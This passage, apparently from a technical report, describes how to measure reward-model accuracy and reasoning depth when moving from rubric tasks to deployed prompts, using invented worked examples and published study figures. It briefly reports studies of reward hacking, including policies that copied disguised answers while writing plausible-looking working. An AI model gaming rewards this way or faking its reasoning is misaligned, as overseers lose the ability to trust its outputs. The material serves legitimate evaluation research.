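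The developer should test every combination of the two sets of prompts and two sources of responses, with and without a rubric, for a total of eight conditions. This requires only four sets of prompts and responses, because the reward model can grade each set both with and without the rubric.

### A worked example

The accuracies below are invented. The same model wrote the responses in all four conditions, so only the prompts and the rubric vary.

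| Invented accuracy | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-type prompts | 88% | 78% |
| Deployed prompts | 84% | 66% |

The whole gap runs from the top left to the bottom right, 88 − 66 = 22 points. Changing only the prompts costs 88 − 84 = 4 points, and removing only the rubric costs 88 − 78 = 10. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy on deployed prompts without a rubric would be 74%. It is 66%, and the missing 8 points are the interaction:

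interaction = whole gap − loss from prompts − loss from missing rubric = 22 − 4 − 10 = 8

The small loss from the prompts suggests that the reward model, when it has criteria, can apply them to unfamiliar material. If this had been the largest loss, the developer would first check whether the model relies on superficial cues or lacks knowledge of the new subjects.

The 10-point loss occurs on familiar kinds of prompts, so unfamiliar subjects can't explain it. Testing the model with an empty rubric in the training layout would help show whether it lacks checks of its own or depends on the layout.

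The interaction means that removing the rubric lowers performance more on deployed prompts (18 points) than on training tasks (10 points). One explanation is that the model was trained with criteria for many prompts similar to the training tasks and can partly reproduce them without the rubric, but has learned none for a new kind of question. An interaction near zero would suggest two separate faults. A negative one would mean that the losses overlap, perhaps because the model misjudges the same difficult items under either change.

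Moving from familiar to deployed prompts lowers accuracy by 4 points when there is a rubric and by 12 when there isn't, so it would be misleading to attribute only 4 of the 22 points to the prompts. Good rubrics for deployed prompts would recover 18 points. Making the model as accurate on deployed prompts as on familiar ones, still without rubrics, would recover 12. These add up to more than 22 because either fix would remove the interaction, which is the extra 8 points lost when deployed prompts also lack rubrics.

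The size of the interaction also depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a proportional change in errors. With a rubric, moving to deployed prompts raises the error rate from 12% to 16%, an increase of a third. The same proportional increase without a rubric would raise it from 22% to about 29%, leaving only about 5 of the interaction's 8 points to explain. A small interaction in percentage points may just reflect that the same proportional increase adds more points where errors are already common.

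If the comparison also varied the source of the responses, the developer would fill in a second table for the current policy's responses. A uniform drop across that table would suggest that the new responses are harder to grade whatever the prompt. A drop mainly in the column without a rubric would suggest that the policy has learned a style that the reward model scores too highly when it has no rubric.

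### How large the losses have been

Early measurements found that artificial changes to prompts and responses modestly lowered reward model accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar data. Replacing some words of the responses with random ones lowered accuracy to 65.7%, and translating the prompts lowered it to 70.3%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because neither change resembles the difference between a rubric task and a deployed prompt.

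Changing the rubric has produced larger effects, although the recent measurements come from judges, not reward models trained on rubric tasks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) repeated the RubricBench comparison with newer models. One judge was 59.0% accurate with rubrics it wrote itself and 24.1 points more accurate with human-written ones. GPT-5.4 reached only 60.3% with its own rubrics, so using a stronger judge did little to close the gap.

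RubricBench probably exaggerates the benefit of a rubric because it favours misleading pairs. Without a rubric, many of the judges and reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested picked the better response less than half the time. On ordinary traffic, the better response is often also the better presented one, so the lack of a rubric should reduce accuracy less.

The effect of rubrics also varies between judges, so a developer can't rely on an estimate from another model. *EvoLM* (2026) compares rubrics from a generator trained to write them with rubrics from an ordinary prompted model. The trained generator's rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%, but raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B by only 3.4 points.

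### New questions and stronger models' responses

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates prompts from responses most carefully. The study measures how well a judge trained on current questions and responses performs on future ones. The judges had no rubrics, so the study covers two of the three factors.

The main test used DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. The team sampled 20 responses to each problem from each of nine language models. The weaker, mostly older models answered correctly 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The team then paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't choose the winner by recognising a better model's style. The test sets for the weaker and stronger models used the same questions, so differences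 in question difficulty didn't affect the comparison.

Three language models served as judges after training on explanations written by GPT-4o. One method trained the judge to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to favour those explanations over ones that reached the wrong verdict. A third method combined the two. A judge earned a point only if it chose the correct response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

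The team tested the judges on new responses, both to questions the judges had trained on and to questions they had never seen. The accuracies below are for judges trained with the combined recipe on weaker models' responses. The lower four rows are calculated from the published figures as in the worked example, with small differences due to rounding.

| Accuracy, or loss in points | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
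| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen questions, weaker models' responses | 63.4% | 61.4% | 76.9% |
| Unseen questions, weaker models' responses | 58.5% | 56.7% | 71.4% |
| Seen questions, stronger models' responses | 60.5% | 56.4% | 71.9% |
| Unseen questions, stronger models' responses | 55.3% | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole gap | 8.1 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Loss from unseen questions | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Loss from stronger models' responses | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
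| Interaction | 0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

Each change lowers performance by a few points, and here their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects. This isn't always the case, since the same calculation for Ministral-8B trained with DPO alone gives an interaction of almost −4 points.

On unseen questions, judges trained on weaker models' responses lost 0.9 to 6.2 points across all the recipes when they moved to stronger models' responses. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the loss was at most 1.8 points. Moving to unseen questions usually caused a larger loss, up to 10.2 points for one judge on the mathematics problems and 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro.

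#### How much of the loss comes from training

Singh and colleagues also report that, before training, the judges did almost as well on the "unseen" questions as on the "seen" ones. The difference was 1.7 points for Llama and less than half a point for the others on weaker models' responses. Since the two sets were about equally hard, most of the loss on unseen questions must come from training, in which the judges learned something about particular questions that didn't carry over to new ones.

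On unseen questions, the judges did worse on the stronger models' responses even before training, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral. After training with the combined recipe, the drops were 3.2, 3.5 and 6.2 points. For Llama and Ministral, the two smaller judges, the stronger models' responses seem simply to have been harder to grade, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges scored not far above chance, which limited how far their scores could drop.

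Even so, the choice of training responses mattered. Judges trained on stronger models' responses always graded such responses better than judges trained on weaker models' responses did, by 0.3 to 7.6 points on the mathematics problems. They also graded weaker models' responses fairly well, scoring from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those responses. Further training an existing judge on stronger models' responses reduced its loss on them in all three cases tried. For Llama, the loss fell from 5.5 points to 2.9.

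These losses probably understate how much harm a change of prompts can do, because the unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions and were of the same kind. Going from mathematics problems to requests for medical advice is a larger change for a reward model.

### When everything changes together

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied larger changes by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. All the models were the older kind that outputs only a number. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, but they also trained large models on the original labels for comparison.

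One of these comparison models shows why a raw gap can mislead. Trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3, a Llama model was 79.3% accurate on new HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a fall of 18.4 points. But the same model trained directly on Anthropic's data reached only 72.6% there. The fall therefore has two parts:

raw gap = (79.3 − 72.6) + (72.6 − 61.0) ≈ 6.7 + 11.7 points

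The harder test accounts for 6.7 points of the drop, and training on the wrong dataset accounts for the other 11.7, which the paper calls the gold-transfer gap.

Test difficulty can also hide a problem or make it look like a success. A Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 72.5% accurate on that data and 92.6% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF also scored high there, at 89.3%, so the first model's higher score may reflect an easier test rather than better judgment on unfamiliar data.

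The gold-transfer gap averaged 5.2 points across all dataset pairs. Training on a smaller model's labels added another 1.2 points in the simplest version of weak-to-strong training. The paper's own method, which discourages the large model's internal representations from moving far from their starting point, reduced this extra loss to 0.2 points but didn't remove the rest of the gap. One Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 was slightly better than its smaller teacher on that dataset but 2.6 points worse than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

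Le and colleagues warn that their results don't identify a cause, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. The sources of the labels also differ. People chose between two responses for Anthropic's dataset, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset because the labels follow a different standard, even if it is no worse at judging responses.

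The 22-point gap in the worked example would be equally ambiguous if the developer had measured only its two ends. Even the full table doesn't show how much harder the deployed prompts are to grade. Training a second reward model on deployed prompts, as Le and colleagues did with their target datasets, would help to answer this but needs a large set of labels. Running the starting model through the same four conditions takes less work. If that model lost 15 points between the two ends (another invented figure), training on rubric tasks could plausibly explain only the remaining 7.

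## Obtaining reference verdicts and estimating the gap

Every accuracy in the worked example assumes that the reference verdict is right. In practice the reference makes mistakes too. Suppose it picks the wrong response in a share e of pairs, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if the reward model's true accuracy is a,

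measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). If the reference is wrong on 8% of pairs (e = 0.08), the invented 22-point gap would be measured as about 18.5 points.

The problem is worse if the reference makes more mistakes on one kind of prompt than on the other. If a reward model is 88% accurate on both kinds, and the reference is wrong on 2% of training-type pairs and 15% of deployed ones, the measured accuracies are 86.5% and 76.6%. The reference's errors cause the entire gap of about 10 points. This could easily happen, because rubric tasks often come with a reference answer and deployed prompts usually don't.

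Mistakes that the reference shares with the reward model have the opposite effect. If both prefer the tidy response that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate, the item counts as correct and the error goes undetected.

### Experts, model panels and planted errors

Domain experts are the obvious reference for a question like the bicarbonate one, but they are slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues used nine expert annotators for the RubricBench benchmark. For each prompt, two of them independently wrote a rubric and a senior reviewer merged the two. The result was then checked for contradictions and overlap. In a test on 100 pairs, annotators who had these rubrics reached the benchmark's verdict 92% of the time, which is probably close to the best a developer can expect on difficult pairs.

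Experts can make the same errors as a reward model trained on human preferences, since both may favour long or confident answers. Asking the experts to record which requirements each response meets before they choose the better one should reduce this risk.

A panel of stronger language models costs much less. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, used two models to label its factual questions. GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. The team discarded the items on which the two disagreed, about 30%. Discarding disagreements is reasonable for building a benchmark, but in a comparison it removes the hardest items. If it removes more of them from the deployed prompts, it also shrinks the gap. Sending the disagreements to experts keeps those items in the comparison.

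Agreement within a panel is reassuring only if its members make different mistakes. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs, independently, they agree on 82% of pairs and are both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If they always fail on the same pairs, they agree on every pair and 10% of their shared verdicts are wrong. This is why one would choose models from different families, whether the panel has two members or three, as in a study by Scale AI.

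The panel should also exclude models from the reward model's own family. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on different language models ranked responses from eight sources. Reward models built on a given family ranked that family's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did. A panel member from the same family as the reward model could share this preference and would then confirm the reward model's mistakes.

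Response pairs with planted errors need the least grading. The developer takes a good response, changes "150 mEq" to "780 mEq", and knows which version is better without asking anyone. Someone still has to check a sample of the edits, because an edit can fail to introduce the intended error or introduce a second one.

Planted errors tend to be easy to spot. Malik and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on test items built from mistakes models had made naturally than on items in which a model had been told to insert subtle errors. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) created bad answers to medical questions by asking a model to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. A judge could reject many of those as off topic without any medical knowledge. Planted errors are therefore better for testing whether a reward model performs one particular check, such as reading the dose, than for estimating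 its accuracy on ordinary responses.

A sensible compromise is to have a panel judge every item, and have experts judge the items on which the panel disagrees plus a random sample of those on which it agrees. The random sample is necessary because when panel members share a mistake, they agree. It also gives an estimate of e for each kind of prompt.

### What human-written rubrics add

The reference graders may need a rubric of their own, and its quality can matter more than who applies it. Zhang and colleagues had people and a Gemini model judge the same 100 pairs with two different rubrics:

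| Grader | With the experts' rubric | With a rubric written by Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People using the generated rubric did 31 points worse than the model using the experts' rubric. The sample is small, but that difference is far too large to be chance. A developer who saves money by giving expert graders a generated rubric could lose most of the benefit of hiring them.

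Expert rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points on the full benchmark, with the largest gain on safety. One judge's accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 25% to 91%, because its own rubrics had rewarded responses for supplying what the user asked for, even when the expert rubrics required a refusal.

In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to notice the omission and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the calculation, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks for the rate.

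The team also matched generated criteria against the experts' criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched none of the experts'. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be sensible. A language model did the matching, which was strict, and people who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 79% of them.

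Even a short expert rubric helps a lot. Gemini 3 Flash was 75% accurate with two randomly chosen expert criteria and 85% accurate with eight. A developer with a large sample of deployed prompts could therefore ask experts for only the two or three most important requirements for each prompt.

Even with expert rubrics, judges sometimes noticed that a response failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement function. The judge noted that one response supplied only a fragment, but preferred it for its better explanation. A model panel with good rubrics can make the same mistake, so the experts' sample should include pairs in which the winner fails an essential criterion.

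### Choosing what to measure

For a reward model that will supply GRPO's rewards, the most useful measure is how often it correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) calls this step centring. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt 0.2 too high, the mean is also 0.2 too high, and the error cancels.

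An error that affects only some of the responses does not cancel. In the invented bicarbonate example, responses A to D had rewards of 1.00, 0.71, 0.36 and 0.00. If the reward model overvalues tidy arithmetic and adds 0.4 to C alone, C, the dangerous response, rises to 0.76 and overtakes B. A limit on the scale can also make a constant error uneven. If scores can't exceed 1, adding 0.2 to every score leaves A at 1.00 and moves B to 0.91, which cuts A's lead from 0.29 to 0.09.

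A measure that ignores constant errors is

within-prompt accuracy = pairs ranked in the reference's order ÷ pairs in which the reference prefers one response, averaged over prompts

Suppose an expert ranks the four responses A, B, D, C, because D, which says only that a doctor should decide, is safer than C, which recommends 780 mEq. The original rewards put C above D but order the other five pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. The pair they get wrong is the most dangerous one to get wrong, which is a reason to report serious errors separately from the average.

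Comparing responses across different prompts can make a reward model look more accurate than it is. A model that can distinguish easy questions from hard ones will give high scores to answers to easy questions, which are mostly good, and low scores to answers to hard questions, which are mostly poor. Its scores will correlate with quality over the whole dataset even if it ranks the answers to each question at random.

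Ties also matter, because tied responses receive the same advantage. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked for ratings from 1 to 10 often gave several responses the same rating. In Dhole's experiments, judges with general rubrics marked many criteria as met by both the good and the bad response, which also produced ties. Rubrics written for the particular question separated the two responses more often. A tie usually counts as half right, but the developer should also report how often ties occur, since a reward model that ties on everything would score 50%.

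The opposite fault is to give different scores to equally good responses. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, but GRPO would still reinforce whichever scored higher. RewardBench 2 includes questions of this kind and tests whether the difference in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

#### Errors on single criteria

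If the reward model grades each criterion separately, the developer can see which checks fail. The false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the reward model marks as met, and the false-negative rate is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 responses meet the criterion "explains why rapid correction is dangerous", according to the reference verdicts. The reward model gives credit to 18 of those 20 and to 12 of the other 80, so its false-negative rate is 2/20 = 10% and its false-positive rate is 12/80 = 15%. However, 12 of the 30 credited responses, or 40%, don't contain the explanation. A policy can learn to write more responses like those 12, so false positives deserve particular attention in training.

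The reward model in this example is right on 86% of the responses, but a grader that always answered "not met" would be right on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reference marks the criterion as met for 20% of responses and the reward model for 30%, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.63. A grader that always answers "not met" gets a kappa of zero. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so it can fall on deployed prompts because fewer responses there meet the criterion, even if the reward model's error rates stay the same. Reporting the two error rates alongside kappa lets readers check whether this has happened.

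For pairs in random order, chance is 50%, and plain accuracy is enough. RewardBench 2 scores aren't comparable with accuracies on pairs, because most of its tasks are to pick the best of four responses, where chance is 25%.

#### Confidence

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the pairs on which it gives the winner a 90% chance of being better, about 90% should be correct. For a model that outputs scores, a common conversion is

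confidence that A is better = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A reasoning reward model that outputs only a winner has no score to convert, but the developer can run it several times and count how often it picks each response.

Suppose average confidence is 90% in every condition of the worked example. That is close to the 88% accuracy on training-type prompts with a rubric, but accuracy on deployed prompts without a rubric is only 66%, so the model is overconfident there by 24 points. The developer then can't use low confidence to decide which verdicts to send to an expert, because the wrong verdicts look as certain as the right ones.

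### How many items the comparison needs

In the worked example, changing only the prompts lowered accuracy from 88% to 84%. With 500 independent items in each condition, the half-width of the 95% interval for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.043

The loss is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 4.3, so it could be zero. The full gap of 22 points, plus or minus 5, is clearly above zero. The developer would need about 1,200 items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

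Grading the same items twice is more efficient. Suppose the figures of 88% and 84% had instead come from one set of 500 items, graded once in the training layout and once with the headings removed. Items with the same result both times say nothing about the difference. If 30 items went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the half-width is

1.96 × √(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.025

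The same 4-point loss now has an interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because items that are hard in both layouts no longer add noise to the comparison.

The developer can pair the conditions with and without a rubric in this way, but can't pair a training-type prompt with a deployed one. With four independent samples of 500, the margin of error on the 8-point interaction is plus or minus 7.0 points. If the reward model instead grades each item with and without the rubric, and 4% of items go from wrong to right when the rubric is removed (another invented figure), the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

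These formulas assume that items are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, and a single misreading of the question could lead to wrong verdicts on most of them. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, recompute the accuracy each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

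Developers measure a reward model's accuracy because they assume that a more accurate model trains a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence against this assumption. Among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend testing a reward model the way the developer intends to use it.

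Malik and colleagues tested the assumption more fully with RewardBench 2. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions from several standard tests. The quality of the chosen responses correlated strongly (0.87) with the benchmark score. They then used 17 reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the 17.

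| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same family as the policy, highest score in this group | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Same family, much lower score | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Same family, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Different family, highest score of all 17 | 72.9 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy, but among reward models scoring between about 50 and 69, accuracy made almost no difference. The most accurate of the 17 reward models barely improved the policy. It was built on a different language model from the policy, and the problem could not be seen from its score.

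The fourth row is especially relevant to deployed prompts because its two reward models were trained on different prompts from the policy. They scored about as well on the benchmark as the best matched models, but their policies reached only 57.0 and 58.5. This suggests that a change of prompts can harm training in a way that a general benchmark does not detect. The result may not carry over to reasoning reward models, since all of these reward models output only a number.

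#### Scores that are too close together

One explanation is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt. For example, a reward model that gave four responses scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 might rank them perfectly, but its reward variance would be only 0.000125.

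The paper proves that low variance makes learning slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to 1 ÷ (average variance)^(1/3), so a thousandfold drop in average variance makes it ten times longer. Under simplifying assumptions, a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen because accuracy can count all pairs equally, including pairs of responses the policy would almost never write, while learning depends on the responses it does write.

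For the same reason, no reward model is best for every policy. One that clearly separates a weak policy's responses may give a stronger policy's responses nearly identical scores. Accuracy measured on other models' responses can be misleading, so the test pairs should be sampled from the current policy on the prompts used to train it.

The proofs assume exact updates and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in score along with any noise in them. But Razin and colleagues report that the practical conclusions held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and sampled updates like GRPO's. In some cases, a substitute reward model with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did. A developer can measure the variance without reference verdicts, after putting the scores of different reward models on a common scale.

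#### Falling confidence

*Reward Auditor* also looks beyond the ranking. For each pair, it converts the difference in score into confidence in the better response, then alters the prompt or the responses and measures how far the confidence falls. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves accuracy unchanged but still counts as damage. The size of the effect is

effect size = average fall in confidence ÷ standard deviation of the falls

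To check whether an effect could be due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the individual drops many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. Across 26 reward models, restyling or translating the responses lowered performance on chat questions more than adding noise to the prompts did.

The study then tested whether this measure, which it calls suitability risk, predicts what happens in training. It trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on ordinary chat data and one on altered prompts and restyled responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The more suitability risk a reward model had, the less often the policy trained on altered data won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.467), whereas a useful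 measure would have had a clearly positive correlation.

This is weaker evidence against accuracy than it looks. With ten reward models, a correlation of −0.261 has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.8 to +0.4, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The study also chose five reward models with low suitability risk and five with high risk, which favours suitability risk in the comparison. It tested the change in accuracy after alterations, so it has little bearing on whether accuracy on the policy's own responses predicts good training.

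## Measuring how deeply the reward model reasons

Reasoning depth is the number of relevant checks that a reward model carries out and that affect its verdict, so measuring it requires examining both the written trace and the trace's effect on the verdict. Accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning has become shallower on deployed prompts. A reward model can carry out as many relevant checks as before and still lose accuracy, perhaps because it has less knowledge of the new subjects. It can also check less and still choose the right responses if the new pairs are easy.

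The five tests below are ordered from the easiest to run to the most informative. Each compares one reward model's behavior on matched rubric tasks and deployed prompts. This comparison is a proposal, although researchers have tried most of the tests in other settings.

| Test | What it measures | Published precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Compare trace lengths | How much the reward model writes, and how often it writes nothing | Reward models and policies |
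| 2. Count the checks and the quoted evidence | What the reward model examined, according to its trace | Judges and reward models |
| 3. Plant errors that take one, two or three steps to detect | How far the checking goes | Partial: judges facing planted errors, but not sorted by number of steps |
| 4. Cut the reasoning short, or replace it | Whether the verdict depends on the trace | Policies |
| 5. Force longer reasoning, or supply a rubric | Whether the lost accuracy comes back | Judges that had no training on rubric tasks |

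### Trace length

The developer can start by using logs to measure the median number of tokens per trace and the share of verdicts with an empty or one-line trace. The second figure is easier to interpret because a short trace may contain every necessary check, while an empty one contains none. The developer should separately count traces that hit the token limit.

Removing a rubric shortens traces even when the model reasons just as deeply, because a model given a seven-item rubric tends to write a paragraph on each item. Running the starting model on the same test items, as for accuracy, shows how much of the change in length comes from training.

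Evidence is mixed on whether length is a sign of effort. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The policies learned to copy the answer but still wrote plausible working, whose length changed during training much as it did in honest policies. But in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that policies whose reasoning grew longer in training also tended to rely on it more. A large change in length is therefore a reason to run the other tests, but the lack of one does not justify skipping them.

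### Counting checks and evidence

For the second test, a person or a language model reads each trace and lists the distinct requirements the reward model checked, with the evidence quoted for each. "Response B recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours" counts as a check with evidence, while "Response B is more accurate" doesn't count as a check.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, sorted reward models' reasons in a similar way. Before training, most reasons cited something specific in a response. Training on verdicts alone replaced many of them with vague complaints, such as "the code has a logical error", or general praise. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The change didn't show up in the reward for correct verdicts, which followed nearly the same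 course whether or not the team also rewarded good reasons.

Their measurements on unfamiliar material are probably the closest published evidence on how deeply a reward model reasons. They scored the same models on comparisons like those in training and on creative writing, which they treat as a new domain with a different group of annotators.

| Share of human reasons matched | Familiar comparisons | Creative writing |
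| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| After training on verdicts alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| After training on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Verdict-only training worsened the reasons more on creative writing than on familiar comparisons. Rewarding good reasons raised the score by little more than one point on creative writing, although it had helped a lot on familiar comparisons. Neither setting used a rubric, so this is evidence only about a change of prompts.

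The team made every model list the same number of reasons during testing. A developer should do the same, because otherwise a model could raise its score by listing as many reasons as possible.

#### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. A language model extracts the decisive reasons, such as a calculation error in one response, from a reference explanation and then checks whether the reward model identified them.

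spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose reasons fail this check ÷ all correct verdicts

In the paper's example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model rightly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason.

RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter version of *Reward Reasoning Model*, was about as accurate on HelpSteer3 as Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model (74.7% against 74.1%), but its spurious correctness was higher (59.0% against 40.0%). The difference mattered in training, where a policy trained with RRM-32B got worse while one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

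Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, but barely changed that of the 8-billion-parameter version (45.8% before, 44.6% after). Verdict-only training can therefore weaken a model's reasoning, but doesn't always. The absolute figures need some caution because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the reasons, and its own spurious correctness of 5.6% was the lowest of any model tested.

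#### When nobody has written reference reasons

Deployed prompts rarely come with an explanation of the right verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid the need for one. A language model reads the prompt and both responses, but not the reward model's reasoning, and lists the issues that should affect the comparison. Each issue has an importance weight. The method then matches the claims in the trace to the issues, using each claim only once:

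coverage = sum of (importance × quality of match × validity of the claim) ÷ total importance

A claim is valid if the evidence supports it and it follows from its premises. It can't be more valid than the weakest claim it rests on. Suppose the list for a bicarbonate comparison contains the unsafe first dose (importance 5), the quality of the explanation (3) and the arithmetic (2). In its trace, the reward model checks the arithmetic correctly, discusses the explanation but half misreads it (validity 0.5), and never mentions the unsafe dose. The trace's coverage is (2 × 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.35.

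Sun and colleagues also score whether the claims are sound and whether together they justify the verdict, even when anything the trace leaves open is read in the least favourable way. In their experiments, rewarding all three qualities improved both the judge's accuracy and its reasons. A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to subtle differences between responses, compared with 73.5% when the team chose training examples by verdict alone.

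The list of issues is the weak point. If the model that writes it overlooks the danger of rapid correction, a trace that ignores the danger is not penalized. Adding to the list the essential requirements that experts supplied for the reference verdicts would guard against this.

#### Breadth and depth

A higher count isn't always better. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish breadth, the number of different principles a reward model considers, from depth, how thoroughly it works through each one. (This report's definition of reasoning depth includes both.) They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model to imitate each style. For breadth, they merged the principles from several independent evaluations. For depth, the model solved the problem itself before judging the responses. A mixed version learned breadth for questions of preference and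 depth for questions with a correct answer.

| Style imitated | Accuracy on preference | Accuracy on correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% |

In one case, a user asked a question in Japanese and one response was in English. The broad evaluation flagged the language mismatch, while the deep one covered the history of Afghanistan and Pakistan and favored the English response. In another case, the deep evaluation identified a mistake about the reactivity of metals that the broad one missed because the wrong response was longer and more detailed.

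After further training on verdicts, the deep version caught up with the broad one on preference, with both at 71.0%. On correctness, the broad version still scored lower, at 71.5% against 77.7%. The trade-off therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. The developer should compare counts of checks only within one type of prompt, because a drop from six checks to three is more worrying for a request for travel advice than for an arithmetic problem.

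Even a trace with five checks may just restate one overall impression five times. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2025) collected human verdicts on separate criteria for pairs of responses to questions about images, then had judges assess all the criteria in one pass instead of one at a time. On open-ended questions where two criteria favoured different responses, GPT-4o's rate of matching the human verdicts fell from 45% to 26%, while GPT-5's rose from 39% to 44%. Asking the reward model about each criterion separately on a small sample would show whether its checks are distinct.

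### Planting errors at different depths

Counting depends on what the reward model writes about its checks. Planted errors test whether it can find something. The developer creates them in the same way as for reference verdicts, but sorts them by the number of steps needed to detect them. For the bicarbonate question, the errors could be:

- **One step:** the response gives the patient's weight as 56 kg. Comparing this with the prompt is enough.
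- **Two steps:** the response reports 0.3 × 65 × 40 as 870 mEq. The reward model has to work out the product and then compare the results.
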